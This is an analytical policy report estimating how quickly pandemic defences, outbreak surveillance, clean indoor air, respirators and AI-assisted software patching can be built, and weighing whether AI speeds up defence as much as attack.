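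Faster design would save little time on vaccines for familiar types of virus. Moderna settled on the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public, so a perfect AI designer would have saved at most two of the 342 days the vaccine took. AI could help much more by designing prototype vaccines, before an outbreak, for virus families that nobody has studied closely. It could also help much more with finding drugs, which takes longer than designing vaccines. It would help less with the human trials that follow.

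Smaller trials could save more time if scientists had good markers of protection, such as an antibody level known to prevent disease. A few hundred volunteers are enough to show that a vaccine produces that level, whereas Pfizer needed 44,000 to show that its Covid-19 vaccine prevented disease. But rare harms would be discovered only after authorisation. This can happen even with vaccines approved outside an emergency. In August 2025 the US regulator suspended the licence for IXCHIQ, a chikungunya vaccine it had approved for adults in 2023, because of serious side effects, mostly in people over 65.

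Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the disease. Suppose 3,000 people have taken a vaccine in trials without serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so if a million health workers then take the vaccine, up to 1,000 might be seriously harmed. If the disease would otherwise kill 2% of them and the vaccine halves that, vaccination saves 10,000 lives. If the disease would kill only 0.1%, vaccination saves 500, and the harm might outweigh the benefit. Quick authorisation makes much more sense for a deadly engineered virus than for a mild one. Even then, widely publicised harm could put people off later vaccines, and hesitancy is already growing.

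In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to a virus, so they don't have to wait for natural infections. A trial of 40 people would give strong evidence of efficacy within weeks if 16 of the 20 unvaccinated volunteers caught the virus but only two of the 20 vaccinated volunteers did. Such studies would also work when an outbreak is too small for an ordinary trial. Researchers had to abandon one trial of an Ebola drug because the outbreak was fading.

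Preparing a challenge study takes time too, because scientists must grow a pure stock of the virus and find a dose that infects people without making them dangerously ill. The first one for Covid-19 began in Britain in March 2021, three months after public vaccination started there. Its volunteers were healthy adults under 30, and results from such a group cannot show how well a vaccine would protect old people. Few ethics committees would allow a challenge study of a virus that often kills young people and has no reliable treatment. Challenge studies may be more useful before an outbreak, when scientists can use milder relatives of dangerous viruses to learn which immune responses protect people.

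### What a live exercise would show

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says that the systems for rapid activation "remain under-tested". In a realistic exercise, organisers would choose a mild virus without warning anyone, release its genetic sequence and time the response. Developers would adapt a real prototype, factories would switch production, and trial sites would recruit real volunteers. Regulators would review the results as if in an emergency, and health services would send doses, or harmless substitutes, to ordinary clinics. The full-scale exercises that Feldman and Feldman want would also test every stage together, starting from a simulated AI-designed pathogen.

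The organisers would measure each stage against CEPI's plan. They would record whether the first batch suitable for human use arrived within five weeks, how many trial sites enrolled a volunteer within a week of receiving it, how many doses the factories had released by day 100, and how many had reached a rural clinic. If the whole exercise took 180 days, the organisers would know which stages had caused the delay.

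Organisers should run the exercise at least twice, once with a virus from a family that has a prototype vaccine and once with one from a family that doesn't. Comparing the results would show how much time a prototype saves. The exercise could not show whether the vaccine stops a dangerous disease, or whether frightened people would accept it. If only one country took part, it could also make supplies look easier to get than they would be in a real pandemic, when every manufacturer would be ordering the same enzymes and lipids at the same time.

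## How long early warning and cleaner indoor air take to build

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days comes too late for many people unless something slows the outbreak first. Early warning and cleaner indoor air could help, and both work against pathogens that nobody has seen before. Governments can therefore start building these defences before anyone forecasts a particular threat, which gives them more time than the warning time and adaptation buffer alone would allow.

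### Reading everything in a sample

Most surveillance uses PCR, a sensitive and fairly cheap test that detects only the pathogens a laboratory has chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample as short fragments, which software compares with databases of known organisms. A fragment that resembles a dangerous virus but doesn't match it exactly, or that joins material from different sources, may be a sign of something new or engineered. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, also describe a compromise called hybrid capture, which picks out genetic material from a long list of known pathogens but can miss an unfamiliar one.

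Wastewater includes material from people who never see a doctor, but viruses make up a tiny part of it. Respiratory viruses are especially scarce, so the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in Boston, according to its *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*. Hospitals can sequence samples from patients whose ordinary tests found nothing. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* notes that doctors already do this on a small scale, for example with travellers who return to Britain with a fever.

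### How many people catch a virus before the alarm

SecureBio's detection group, until recently called the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), has modelled how much sequencing early warning requires. Rice (2024), in *NAO Cost Estimate*, considers a single site where an outbreak grows exponentially and the alarm sounds once the laboratory has counted enough fragments of the virus. Leaving out a small correction for the sampling interval, the result is

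fragments per day = (r + β) × K / (b × c) × e^(r × d).

In this formula, r is the outbreak's daily growth rate, β is the daily rate at which people recover, and K is the number of viral fragments that triggers an alarm. Of the other terms, b is the share of fragments that would come from the virus if everyone had it, c is the share of people who have caught it at any point before the alarm, and d is the delay in days between taking a sample and analysing it.

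Suppose, with invented inputs, that cases double every five days, people recover in seven days on average, ten fragments trigger an alarm and b is one in a million. With a seven-day delay, the laboratory must read about 740 million fragments a day to raise the alarm by the time 1% of people have caught the virus. At $1,000 per billion fragments, that costs about $270,000 a year. Raising the alarm at 0.1% costs ten times as much.

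Cutting the processing delay from seven days to three reduces the sequencing needed by 43% in this example, while sampling weekly rather than continuously increases it by only about 8%. But fragment counts vary randomly, so Rice expects a laboratory to need 1.5 to 3 times as much sequencing for a 95% chance of meeting its target.

The most uncertain input is b, which varies by several orders of magnitude between viruses and between studies. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a method for estimating sensitivity from real wastewater data. The study's preprint estimated that detection at 1% incidence would cost a mean of roughly $19,000 a year for a virus like norovirus and $2.9 million for one like SARS-CoV-2.

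Rice's formula covers only one site, but a simple example shows the trade-off in monitoring several. Suppose there are ten equal cities, and the sequencing budget is just enough to detect an outbreak in one city once 1% of its people have caught the virus. If the laboratory splits that budget across all ten, it would detect an outbreak confined to one city only when 10% of that city's people had caught the virus, about 17 days later if cases double every five days. But if it monitors only one city and the outbreak starts in another, it can't detect the outbreak until the virus travels to the monitored city. Airports are an obvious choice of site because they are well connected, and *Sample Prevalence vs Global Prevalence* discusses both this delay and whether well-connected places are the best to monitor.

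*Updating the NAO Simulator* estimates what share of people would have caught a virus by the time such an alarm came. After an update that made the simulator's estimates less optimistic, the median share was 1.2% for a virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2 and 2.5% for one that sheds like influenza A. In the worst tenth of simulations, the shares were at least 6.5% and 14%.

If cases kept doubling every five days, a virus that had reached 1.2% of people would reach everyone in about a month. Hospitals would probably notice a fast virus sooner than that if it made people seriously ill. The NAO worries more about a "stealth" pathogen, such as a faster-spreading relative of HIV, that infects many people before anyone looks sick. If cases of such a virus doubled every 30 days, an alarm at 1.2% would leave more than six months to respond.

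### What the existing programmes cover

From 2020 to 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance. This paid for some 1,500 sites covering about 45% of the population, according to Adalja and colleagues, but most programmes used PCR to look for known diseases.

Metagenomic coverage is much thinner. By December 2025, CASPER, a network of laboratories that includes SecureBio, had sampled 27 sites serving 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. Lungfish (2026) reports weekly sampling and sequencing at 30 sites in 11 states. A Texas state programme samples about 50 sites in 16 cities and tests for thousands of viruses. It found measles in Houston's wastewater in January 2025, when the state had gone two years without a confirmed case, according to Straight Arrow's *Inside the high-stakes quest to find cancer-causing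 viruses in city sewers*.

SecureBio (2026) reports that CASPER has detected a single measles case among more than a million people, but it says it can't judge CASPER's sensitivity to measles without knowing how many cases were missed. CASPER's fastest warning reached a health department seven days after sampling. SecureBio thinks it can cut this to five days, and to three with heavy investment. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, CASPER's data have also revealed a harmless engineered virus from vaccine research, so the software can recognise at least some engineered sequences.

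The CDC programme for international travellers collects nasal swabs from volunteers and wastewater from aircraft. *CDC Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Program Expands to Miami and Chicago*, from the programme's partner Ginkgo Bioworks, lists nine airports. According to Jauns.lv's *Zinātnieki*, scientists in a pilot with Britain analysed 424 wastewater samples from transatlantic flights and found one Covid-19 variant four weeks before it spread widely in the United States. Air sampling gives mixed results. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that influenza in the air closely tracked national cases, but SARS-CoV-2 was in 98.3% of air samples and its levels did not significantly track other measures.

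Britain is starting on a smaller budget. Its health security agency, the UKHSA, is spending £3 million over two years to extend a programme called PRISM to hospital wastewater and busy places such as transport hubs. PRISM can look for known and unknown pathogens in the same sample.

### Two to three years for a national network

IFP recommends that the CDC spend $80 million a year on metagenomic early warning. An earlier Institute for Progress essay breaks that figure down:

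| Part of the network | Cost per year | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | detection before 0.015% of air travellers have caught a respiratory virus |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | detection before 0.04% of travellers have caught a virus |
| Patient samples that test negative for known pathogens | $26 million | rapid detection of pathogens that quickly make people ill |

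These shares are far lower than the 1.2% in the NAO's simulator, but they are shares of travellers, not of the whole population, and they also come from simulations. An outbreak that began inside the United States might take some time to show up among travellers.

The essay estimates two to three years to build the network and two to four to develop software to search the data. If funding began in January 2027, the network could be supplying samples by 2029 or 2030, and the analysis could be fully developed perhaps a year later. Laboratories already have the sequencing machines and the methods, so lack of money is a bigger obstacle than the need for new inventions. CDC funding for genomic surveillance fell to about $155 million in the 2026 financial year, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. The $70 million would have to cover everything, including the existing PCR sites,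 and is less than IFP wants for metagenomics alone.

A wastewater network could be fairly cheap too. Adalja and colleagues calculate that testing 1,000 sewer districts twice a week would cost $52 million a year if other districts could match Houston's price of $500 per sample. But CASPER typically reads about a billion fragments per sample, and sequencing that many can cost more than $500 on its own. A cheaper test would probably read fewer fragments and so miss more respiratory viruses.

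Health officials also have to know how to respond to an alarm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a virus appearing in the wastewater of three large cities, its sequence 15% different from known influenza strains. Someone would have to decide whether to warn hospitals, test more people or wait for another sample. The center wants rules and trained staff in place before the technology is in use. Some airport results don't routinely reach the nearest city's health department. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal requirements for coverage and speed of detection, and a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically.

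### Counting clean air

Early warning gives people a reason to act, but cleaner indoor air protects them even without a warning. Infected people breathe out germs in tiny particles that can stay in the air for hours. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, filters trap the particles, and far-UVC light inactivates airborne germs.

Engineers compare these methods by equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the hourly volume of clean air that a method supplies or is equivalent to, divided by the volume of the room. Suppose a 200 m³ classroom gets 400 m³ of outdoor air an hour, or two air changes. Two portable filters that each clean 300 m³ an hour add three more, for a total of five. In a well-mixed room where other losses are small, the concentration of germs is inversely proportional to this total, so the filters cut the concentration by 60%. Each further air change reduces it by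 less than the one before.

In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, which sets targets for clean air during periods of high infection risk. The targets are 15 litres per second for each person in an office, 20 in a classroom and 35 in a hospital patient's room. For 25 people in the example classroom, the target is nine air changes an hour, which would take five portable filters in addition to the ventilation. The standard is voluntary unless a government or building owner adopts it. IFP wants the US health department to recommend updates based on new evidence, and Congress to give building owners incentives to buy air-cleaning equipment.

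To estimate roughly how much this could slow an outbreak, suppose that each case infects three people (R = 3), cases double every five days, and half of all infections happen through shared air in public buildings. Raising every such building from two air changes to nine would prevent about 78% of those infections, or 39% of the total, and R would fall to 1.8. In a simple model where the growth rate is proportional to R − 1, the doubling time would rise to 12 days. That is close to the 15 days needed to keep an outbreak of 1,000 cases below 100,000 until the first vaccine doses. The benefit would be smaller if more people caught the virus at home or in close conversation.

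### Far-UVC

Far-UVC lamps could supply the equivalent of much more than nine air changes an hour. In a room-sized test chamber with three ordinary air changes an hour, Eadie and colleagues (2022) used five lamps to reduce live airborne bacteria by 98.4%, the equivalent of 184 additional air changes an hour. Buonanno and colleagues (2024) tested lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages, and found that the amount of infectious mouse norovirus in the air fell by 99.8%. Both experiments measured airborne germs, so they don't show how many human infections the lamps would prevent.

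Older germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers keep their light near the ceiling or inside air ducts. Far-UVC, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the dead outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. Hairless mice exposed to it for 66 weeks developed no skin cancer. But nobody has followed large numbers of people, including children, through decades of exposure. Experts also disagree about a safe dose. In 2022 the ACGIH, a US body that recommends workplace limits, raised its eight-hour limit for the eyes to 161 millijoules per square centimetre, about seven times the older limit that international guidelines had used.

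The lamps also turn some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with fragrances and cleaning products to form other pollutants. Ozone builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, which also need the lamps most. Owners can reduce it by paying for more ventilation or carbon filters, or by using fewer lamps and accepting less protection. IFP wants the government to fund large trials of far-UVC and of glycol vapours, chemicals that can also inactivate airborne germs.

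Lamp production could be another limit. The United States has roughly three million classrooms, and putting four lamps in each would take 12 million. If manufacturers made 200,000 lamps in the first year (an invented figure) and doubled output every year, they would need about six years.

### Hospitals first, then schools and offices

Permanent improvements to buildings are slow because ventilation equipment commonly lasts 15 to 25 years. If owners upgraded equipment only when they replaced it, after 20 years on average, it would take about 18 years for nine in ten buildings to have better equipment. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 41% of school districts already needed to update or replace heating and ventilation systems in at least half of their schools.

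Portable filters are much quicker to install because they only need a power socket. The estimate below assumes that the United States spends 2027 choosing suppliers and can then buy five million filters a year. It also assumes two filters per hospital bed, five per classroom and one for every ten office workers.

| Buildings | Filters needed | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, about 900,000 beds | 1.8 million | spring 2028 |
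| Schools, about 3 million classrooms | 15 million | spring 2031 |
| Offices, about 50 million workers | 5 million | spring 2032 |

Doubling production would bring the last date forward to early 2030. At $200 each, the filters would cost about $4.4 billion, plus electricity and regular replacement of the filter material. Portable filters can be noisy, and teachers may turn them off, so inspectors would have to measure how much clean air the filters supply in daily use instead of counting deliveries.

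### Respirators

Stockpiling respirators is probably the fastest of these defences, because factories already make approved models and nobody has to alter a building. A well-fitting half-face respirator can cut the particles its wearer inhales by about 90%. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held only about 12 million N95s, the usual disposable type.

By one 2020 estimate, the United States had about 55 million essential workers. If each worked 70 shifts over 100 days and used one N95 per shift, they would need 3.9 billion. At 70 cents each, a stockpile would cost about $2.7 billion, or $540 million a year over a typical five-year shelf life. Reusable rubber respirators are cheaper to keep in reserve. At an assumed $40 each, including spare filters, 55 million would cost $2.2 billion, or $220 million a year if they lasted ten years in storage.

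If factories supplied two million reusable respirators a month, the full stock would take a little over two years. Supplying the ten million workers most essential to hospitals, power stations, water plants and food suppliers first would take five months. A six-month slowdown in AI could therefore make a real difference, as long as the government placed the order at the start. Employers would also need to hold the stock nearby and check that each respirator fits.

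The evidence from trials is weaker than the laboratory figures. Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear N95s or ordinary medical masks while caring for patients. Covid-19 infected 9.3% of the N95 group and 10.5% of the medical mask group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the workers could also catch the virus at home or in the canteen, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. People might also wear respirators more consistently during a much deadlier pandemic.

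### Whether cleaner air prevents infections

Sceptics raise the same objection to air cleaning, which has shown promise in rooms but inconsistent results in daily life. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils in schools with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in schools without them. Later school trials found little benefit, perhaps because children also met on buses and at home. In a recent trial in four Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) recorded 9% fewer respiratory infections when ultraviolet units were on, but the data were consistent with anything from 23% fewer to 9% more. A further analysis of weekly infections found a statistically significant fall of about 12%.

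Other results are more favourable. At a hospital in Cambridge, Conway Morris and colleagues (2022) found SARS-CoV-2 in a ward's air on all five days they tested before switching on air filters, and on none of the five days they tested while the filters ran. An Italian study of more than 10,000 classrooms associated mechanical ventilation with at least 74% fewer infections among pupils. But only about 300 of those classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and their schools may have differed from the rest in other ways.

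The field studies treated only some of the places where people meet, which partly explains their weak results, so they may understate what cleaner air could do if most buildings had it. The results are still a reason not to spend billions based on chamber tests alone. Supporters can point out that filters also remove smoke and may reduce ordinary colds and flu, so the money would not be wasted if no pandemic came. How much the filters would save depends on the same uncertain effect on infections.

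A large randomised trial could settle much of this. Researchers would assign schools or care homes to working filters, far-UVC or inactive units that looked and sounded the same. They would test participants weekly for infection, measure clean air and ozone in every room, and sequence the viruses to tell which infections were caught in the building. If 30% of people would normally become infected, detecting a fall to 24% would take about 50 buildings per group, with 100 participants in each building, assuming moderate similarity between people in the same building. The three groups would need roughly 150 buildings in total, compared with four in the Australian trial.

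Such a trial could start in autumn 2027 and produce results after two winters, in 2029. Hospitals would have their filters by then, but most of the money for schools and offices would still be unspent.

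## Whether AI speeds up defence as much as attack

Filters, respirators and vaccines take time mainly because people have to manufacture, test and install them, which an AI model can't do from a computer. A model can do much more of the work of repairing software, because much of that work is reading and writing code. How much AI helps attackers or defenders therefore depends partly on how much of their work it can speed up.

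### The work that AI cannot shorten

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain the limits of running a program on many processors, describes this effect. If a process takes T days and AI does a share p of it s times faster, then

new time = T × (1 − p + p / s).

Two invented examples show how much p matters. Suppose a defence takes 300 days, including 60 days of thinking work such as design and analysis. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, those 60 days become six, and the defence still takes 240 + 6 = 246 days. If a different 300-day task includes 240 days of thinking work, the same AI reduces the total to 60 + 24 = 84 days.

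If the 84-day task were preparing an attack, the same model would save the attacker 216 days and the defender 54. Even an infinitely fast AI could save the defender only 60 days, the same as shortening the defender's physical work by a quarter. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. Where thinking overlaps with slower physical work, speeding up the thinking may save no time.

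### Knowledge and manufacturing in biology

IFP argues that in biology, attackers mainly lack information and practical skill, while defenders mainly lack manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure. AI supplies information, so it should help attackers more.

Good evidence supports the claim that defenders are held back mainly by work other than research. Moderna took 342 days to get from the published genome of the COVID-19 virus to US emergency authorisation for its vaccine, but it settled on the vaccine's sequence in only two of those days. Respirators and air filters need almost no new science.

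The claim about attackers is harder to confirm. IFP counts hands-on laboratory skill as a kind of knowledge that AI can provide. But in the 2025 trial, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the whole laboratory workflow than novices with only the internet. An attack also involves physical work, so the share that AI can speed up may be well below the 80% in the illustration. Repeating the trial and timing each task, with and without AI, would give a much better estimate of that share.

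Time saved may also be the wrong measure for attackers. They can start whenever they like, so saving 216 days brings one attack forward, whereas a model that lets many more people succeed increases the number of attacks. Amdahl's law doesn't capture that increase, or the difference in scale between releasing a pathogen that spreads by itself and making a vaccine for millions of people.

Attackers may have an advantage even in the thinking work. Feldman and Feldman note that a treatment must meet several requirements at once, while an attacker can start from something that already exists. Many antibiotics and antivirals are not proteins, so designing them requires AI models other than protein models, and these have their own gaps in data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic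 agent designed with a weaker one. If so, giving defenders the best model first would not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

These are mostly arguments, not measurements, but together they make IFP's conclusion plausible for any defence that people must design after an outbreak begins. The conclusion applies much less to defences that people can build beforehand, such as stockpiled respirators, because they don't have to be designed faster than a virus.

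### When software flaws run out

In software, the balance may change as both sides improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a program with N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random and independently. The expected number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

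Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each side finds 10, attackers have about nine that defenders missed. If each finds 50, attackers have about 25. But if each finds 90, attackers have only about nine again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. More searching therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In the model, defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely when they use similar AI tools. But defenders also have to keep up with attackers' investment, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that many companies may not. The basic model also leaves out new flaws and treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it.

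Repairs are easy to add. If defenders fix only a share q of the flaws they find, then for A and D up to N,

S = A × (1 − q × D / N).

By November, maintainers were known to have patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If both sides found all 100 flaws and defenders fixed 12%, attackers could still use 88. Whenever defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, any equal increase in both sides' searching helps attackers, and the later stage that favours defenders is never reached. The 12% should rise as maintainers work through the queue, but finding flaws faster can make software less safe in the meantime.

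Mozilla, which has the staff to fix the flaws it finds, argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that for Firefox "the defects are finite". It reported that Mythos Preview had found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It also argued that attackers had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools missed, and that AI removes this advantage by making such flaws easier to find. Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders, as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

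Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That shows how quickly a well-staffed project can remove flaws, but not how many remain. Running each new model on the same old code would give better evidence. If the flaws are running out, stronger models should find fewer.

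New code can replace the flaws that defenders remove. For example, if programmers add 20 flaws a month and defenders remove a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at 200, where additions and removals are equal. If AI doubles the amount of new code and each line is as faulty as before, the number settles at 400 unless defenders also double the share they remove each month. Mozilla warns that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could then become complex faster than tools improve at finding them. Researchers could test for this by counting serious flaws per thousand lines of new code, separately for code written by people and by AI.

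### Layers and speed

An attacker with an unknown flaw may still have to get past passwords, restricted permissions and alarms. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how well such layers would hold if AI made a huge number of varied attacks possible. If there are n barriers, each barrier fails with probability f, and attackers make k independent attempts, then

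chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − fⁿ)ᵏ.

If ten weak barriers each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempted attacks succeeds is about 0.1%. With nineteen such barriers, the chance would stay below 0.1% even against 5,000 attempts, so nine more barriers offset a thousandfold increase in attempts.

Lohn also considers barriers that only slow attackers down while defenders look for them. A single attacker gets past all n barriers undetected with probability

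e^(−λ × τ × n),

where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time an intruder needs for each barrier. If AI doubles the speed of both sides, this probability stays the same, although faster attackers can make more attempts. It matters far more if only one side gets faster. With 20 barriers, a million attempts and λ × τ = 1, the chance of a breach is about 0.2%. If attackers then become twice as fast and detection doesn't improve, a breach is almost certain, and defenders would need 40 barriers to restore the original risk.

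Attackers who learn from their failures are more dangerous, but better detection still greatly reduces their chance of success. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 barriers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and defenders notice 5% of attempts. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

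These figures are too optimistic for many real networks, because one stolen administrator's password can open several barriers at once. Each barrier also costs money and slows staff, so a small hospital may have only a few. But defenders can slow intruders, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. AISI's Zero Energy test showed that AI can get through a difficult network, but nobody was defending that network, so the test could not measure λ. Repeating it with human and AI defenders would show which side is getting faster.

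In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He identified 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict and concluded that AI will help each side in some respects and hinder it in others.

### How good AI repairs are

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA with ARPA-H, tested whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. Together they found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 68% of the planted flaws, up from 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each completed task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws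 that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total computing costs at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models.

A patch that passes automatic checks can still be wrong. For *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, experts reviewed patches from Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and from a simple patching agent taken from the winning team's system. Both used 2025 models. Among patches that passed every automatic check, 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's were faulty. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and a few added new bugs. Two of the more accurate finalists had error rates of 16% and 21%, partly because they tested their patches more thoroughly.

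Newer models are better at patching, but still make many mistakes. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested Claude models on 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. Patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases, but only 60.7% passed the tests that the developers had written for their own repair. One bug, for example, was in a function that makes lists of numbers in the programming language PHP. A patch can stop the crash by rejecting some inputs that PHP is meant to accept. That may be safe, but it could break programs that use those inputs, so a maintainer would probably reject the patch.

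How well AI fixes software flaws also depends on the task. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) found that only 24.8% of 319 AI-generated patches for 64 Java flaws were fully correct. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the best tool correctly adapted existing fixes to other versions of the same software in 36 of 45 cases. Such tools could help hospitals that cannot move to the latest version.

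Google's AI tool CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Google has since connected it to OSS-Fuzz, which automatically tests open-source programs, so maintainers can receive a patch along with the report of a flaw. Developers using the commercial version still review and approve each patch, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

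AI therefore moves much of the work from writing patches to checking them. A maintainer might need ten hours to write a fix and two hours to review one written by AI. If 60.7% of AI patches are acceptable and the tool tries again after each failure, a good patch takes on average 2 / 0.607 = 3.3 hours of review. The maintainer would then work about three times as fast, a large gain but far smaller than the figure of 45 minutes per patch suggests.

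Installation time limits the benefit further. If AI wrote fixes instantly, the total time to write and install one would fall only from roughly 57 days to 43. Health care would gain even less. It takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors, according to ARPA-H's Jennifer Roberts in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

AI could help here too by testing whether a patch works on an operator's unusual equipment. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that adoption has been slow. Theori, which came third in the contest, had agreements with fewer than five infrastructure operators. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had more success with the US health department, and together they have fixed many flaws in medical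 devices.

### Vaccines, antibodies and outbreak alerts

In biology, AI has sped up design far more than the steps that follow it. Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, used AI agents to design 92 small antibody fragments, two of which showed promising binding to recent Covid-19 variants. The same year, the company Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies for 52 targets. With at most 20 designs per target, the company found at least one that bound for half of the targets, and design and laboratory testing took less than two weeks. But both teams tested only whether the molecules bind to their targets, not whether they are safe or would protect a patient.

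The developers of Eli Lilly's first Covid-19 antibody started from the blood of a recovered patient, which they received in late February 2020, about six weeks after the virus's sequence became public. An AI model that could design a good antibody from the sequence alone would have avoided that wait. The US regulator authorised the antibody 303 days after the sequence's release, so saving six weeks would have shortened the process by about 15%. Five months later the regulator withdrew the authorisation because new variants resisted the treatment. Redesigning antibodies faster might therefore be as valuable as starting sooner, provided regulators did not require a full set of trials for each new version.

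Vaccine development faces the same limits. Researchers at the University of Washington used computers to design the particle in SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in June 2022, about two and a half years after the virus's sequence became public. Its developers still had to run trials and work out production. AI should help more with new drugs and with vaccines against neglected virus families. The best measure of progress there would be how often AI-designed candidates succeed in human trials, and how long they take, compared with conventional ones.

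AI can also search news reports and genetic data for signs of an outbreak. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated service at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan. Human editors at ProMED, a disease-reporting service, sent a more detailed one less than an hour later. Automation could save little time because both services depended on information that had only just become public.

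Sequencing could benefit more from AI, which may recognise a dangerous virus even if it resembles nothing in the databases. IFP wants the US Defense Innovation Unit to keep funding tools for this. But someone still has to collect, transport and process each sample. If analysis took one day of CASPER's seven-day process, making it ten times faster would only cut the total to 6.1 days. If CASPER's laboratories published how long each step takes, others could estimate how much AI would help.

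### What a slowdown would cost defenders

AI's effect on hardening time differs widely between defences.

| Defence | Effect of AI on hardening time | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing code that a company owns | shortens it | share of AI patches that developers accept and never have to correct |
| Repairing open-source code | moves the bottleneck to review | maintainers' hours per accepted patch |
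| Updating hospital and industrial equipment | hardly helps so far | installation times at similar sites with and without AI testing |
| Vaccines for familiar types of virus | hardly helps | days saved in a live exercise |
| Drugs, and vaccines for neglected virus families | shortens design and moves the bottleneck to trials | success rates and times in human trials |
| Detecting outbreaks by sequencing | may improve recognition, but saves little time | unfamiliar viruses recognised in blind tests |
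| Respirators and air filters | hardly helps | faster production or installation with AI |

A slowdown would therefore do little to hold back defences that consist mainly of physical work. It would hold back drug discovery more, because a better model might find candidates that today's models miss.

In software, how much defenders would lose from a delay depends on how much better the delayed model would have been. Le and colleagues found that the share of patches passing developers' tests rose from 48.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60.7% with Opus 4.7. In the review example, a maintainer with the older model would need 4.1 hours per good patch instead of 3.3. Hiring about a quarter more reviewers would make up the difference. Extra reviewers would not be enough for some flaws, though. *SoK* lists seven Java flaws in the contest that neither the finalists nor the two reference tools repaired.

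A slowdown might help software defenders for a while. In the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, whenever attackers and defenders increase their searching for flaws equally, attackers gain as long as defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find. In that case, delaying an AI system that finds flaws faster would leave attackers with fewer usable flaws, unless the same system also raised the share that defenders fix.

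## Gaps in coverage: when the least protected decide the outcome

Faster patches and better vaccines protect only those who receive them, and attackers can look for those who don't. Securing 95% of a country's hospitals could leave the country nearly safe or hardly safer than before, depending on whether attackers can find the other 5% and what they can reach from there.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied this problem for public goods, which benefit everyone no matter who pays for them. The protection that a group enjoys can depend on its members' efforts in three ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, later applied them to computer security and illustrated them with city walls:

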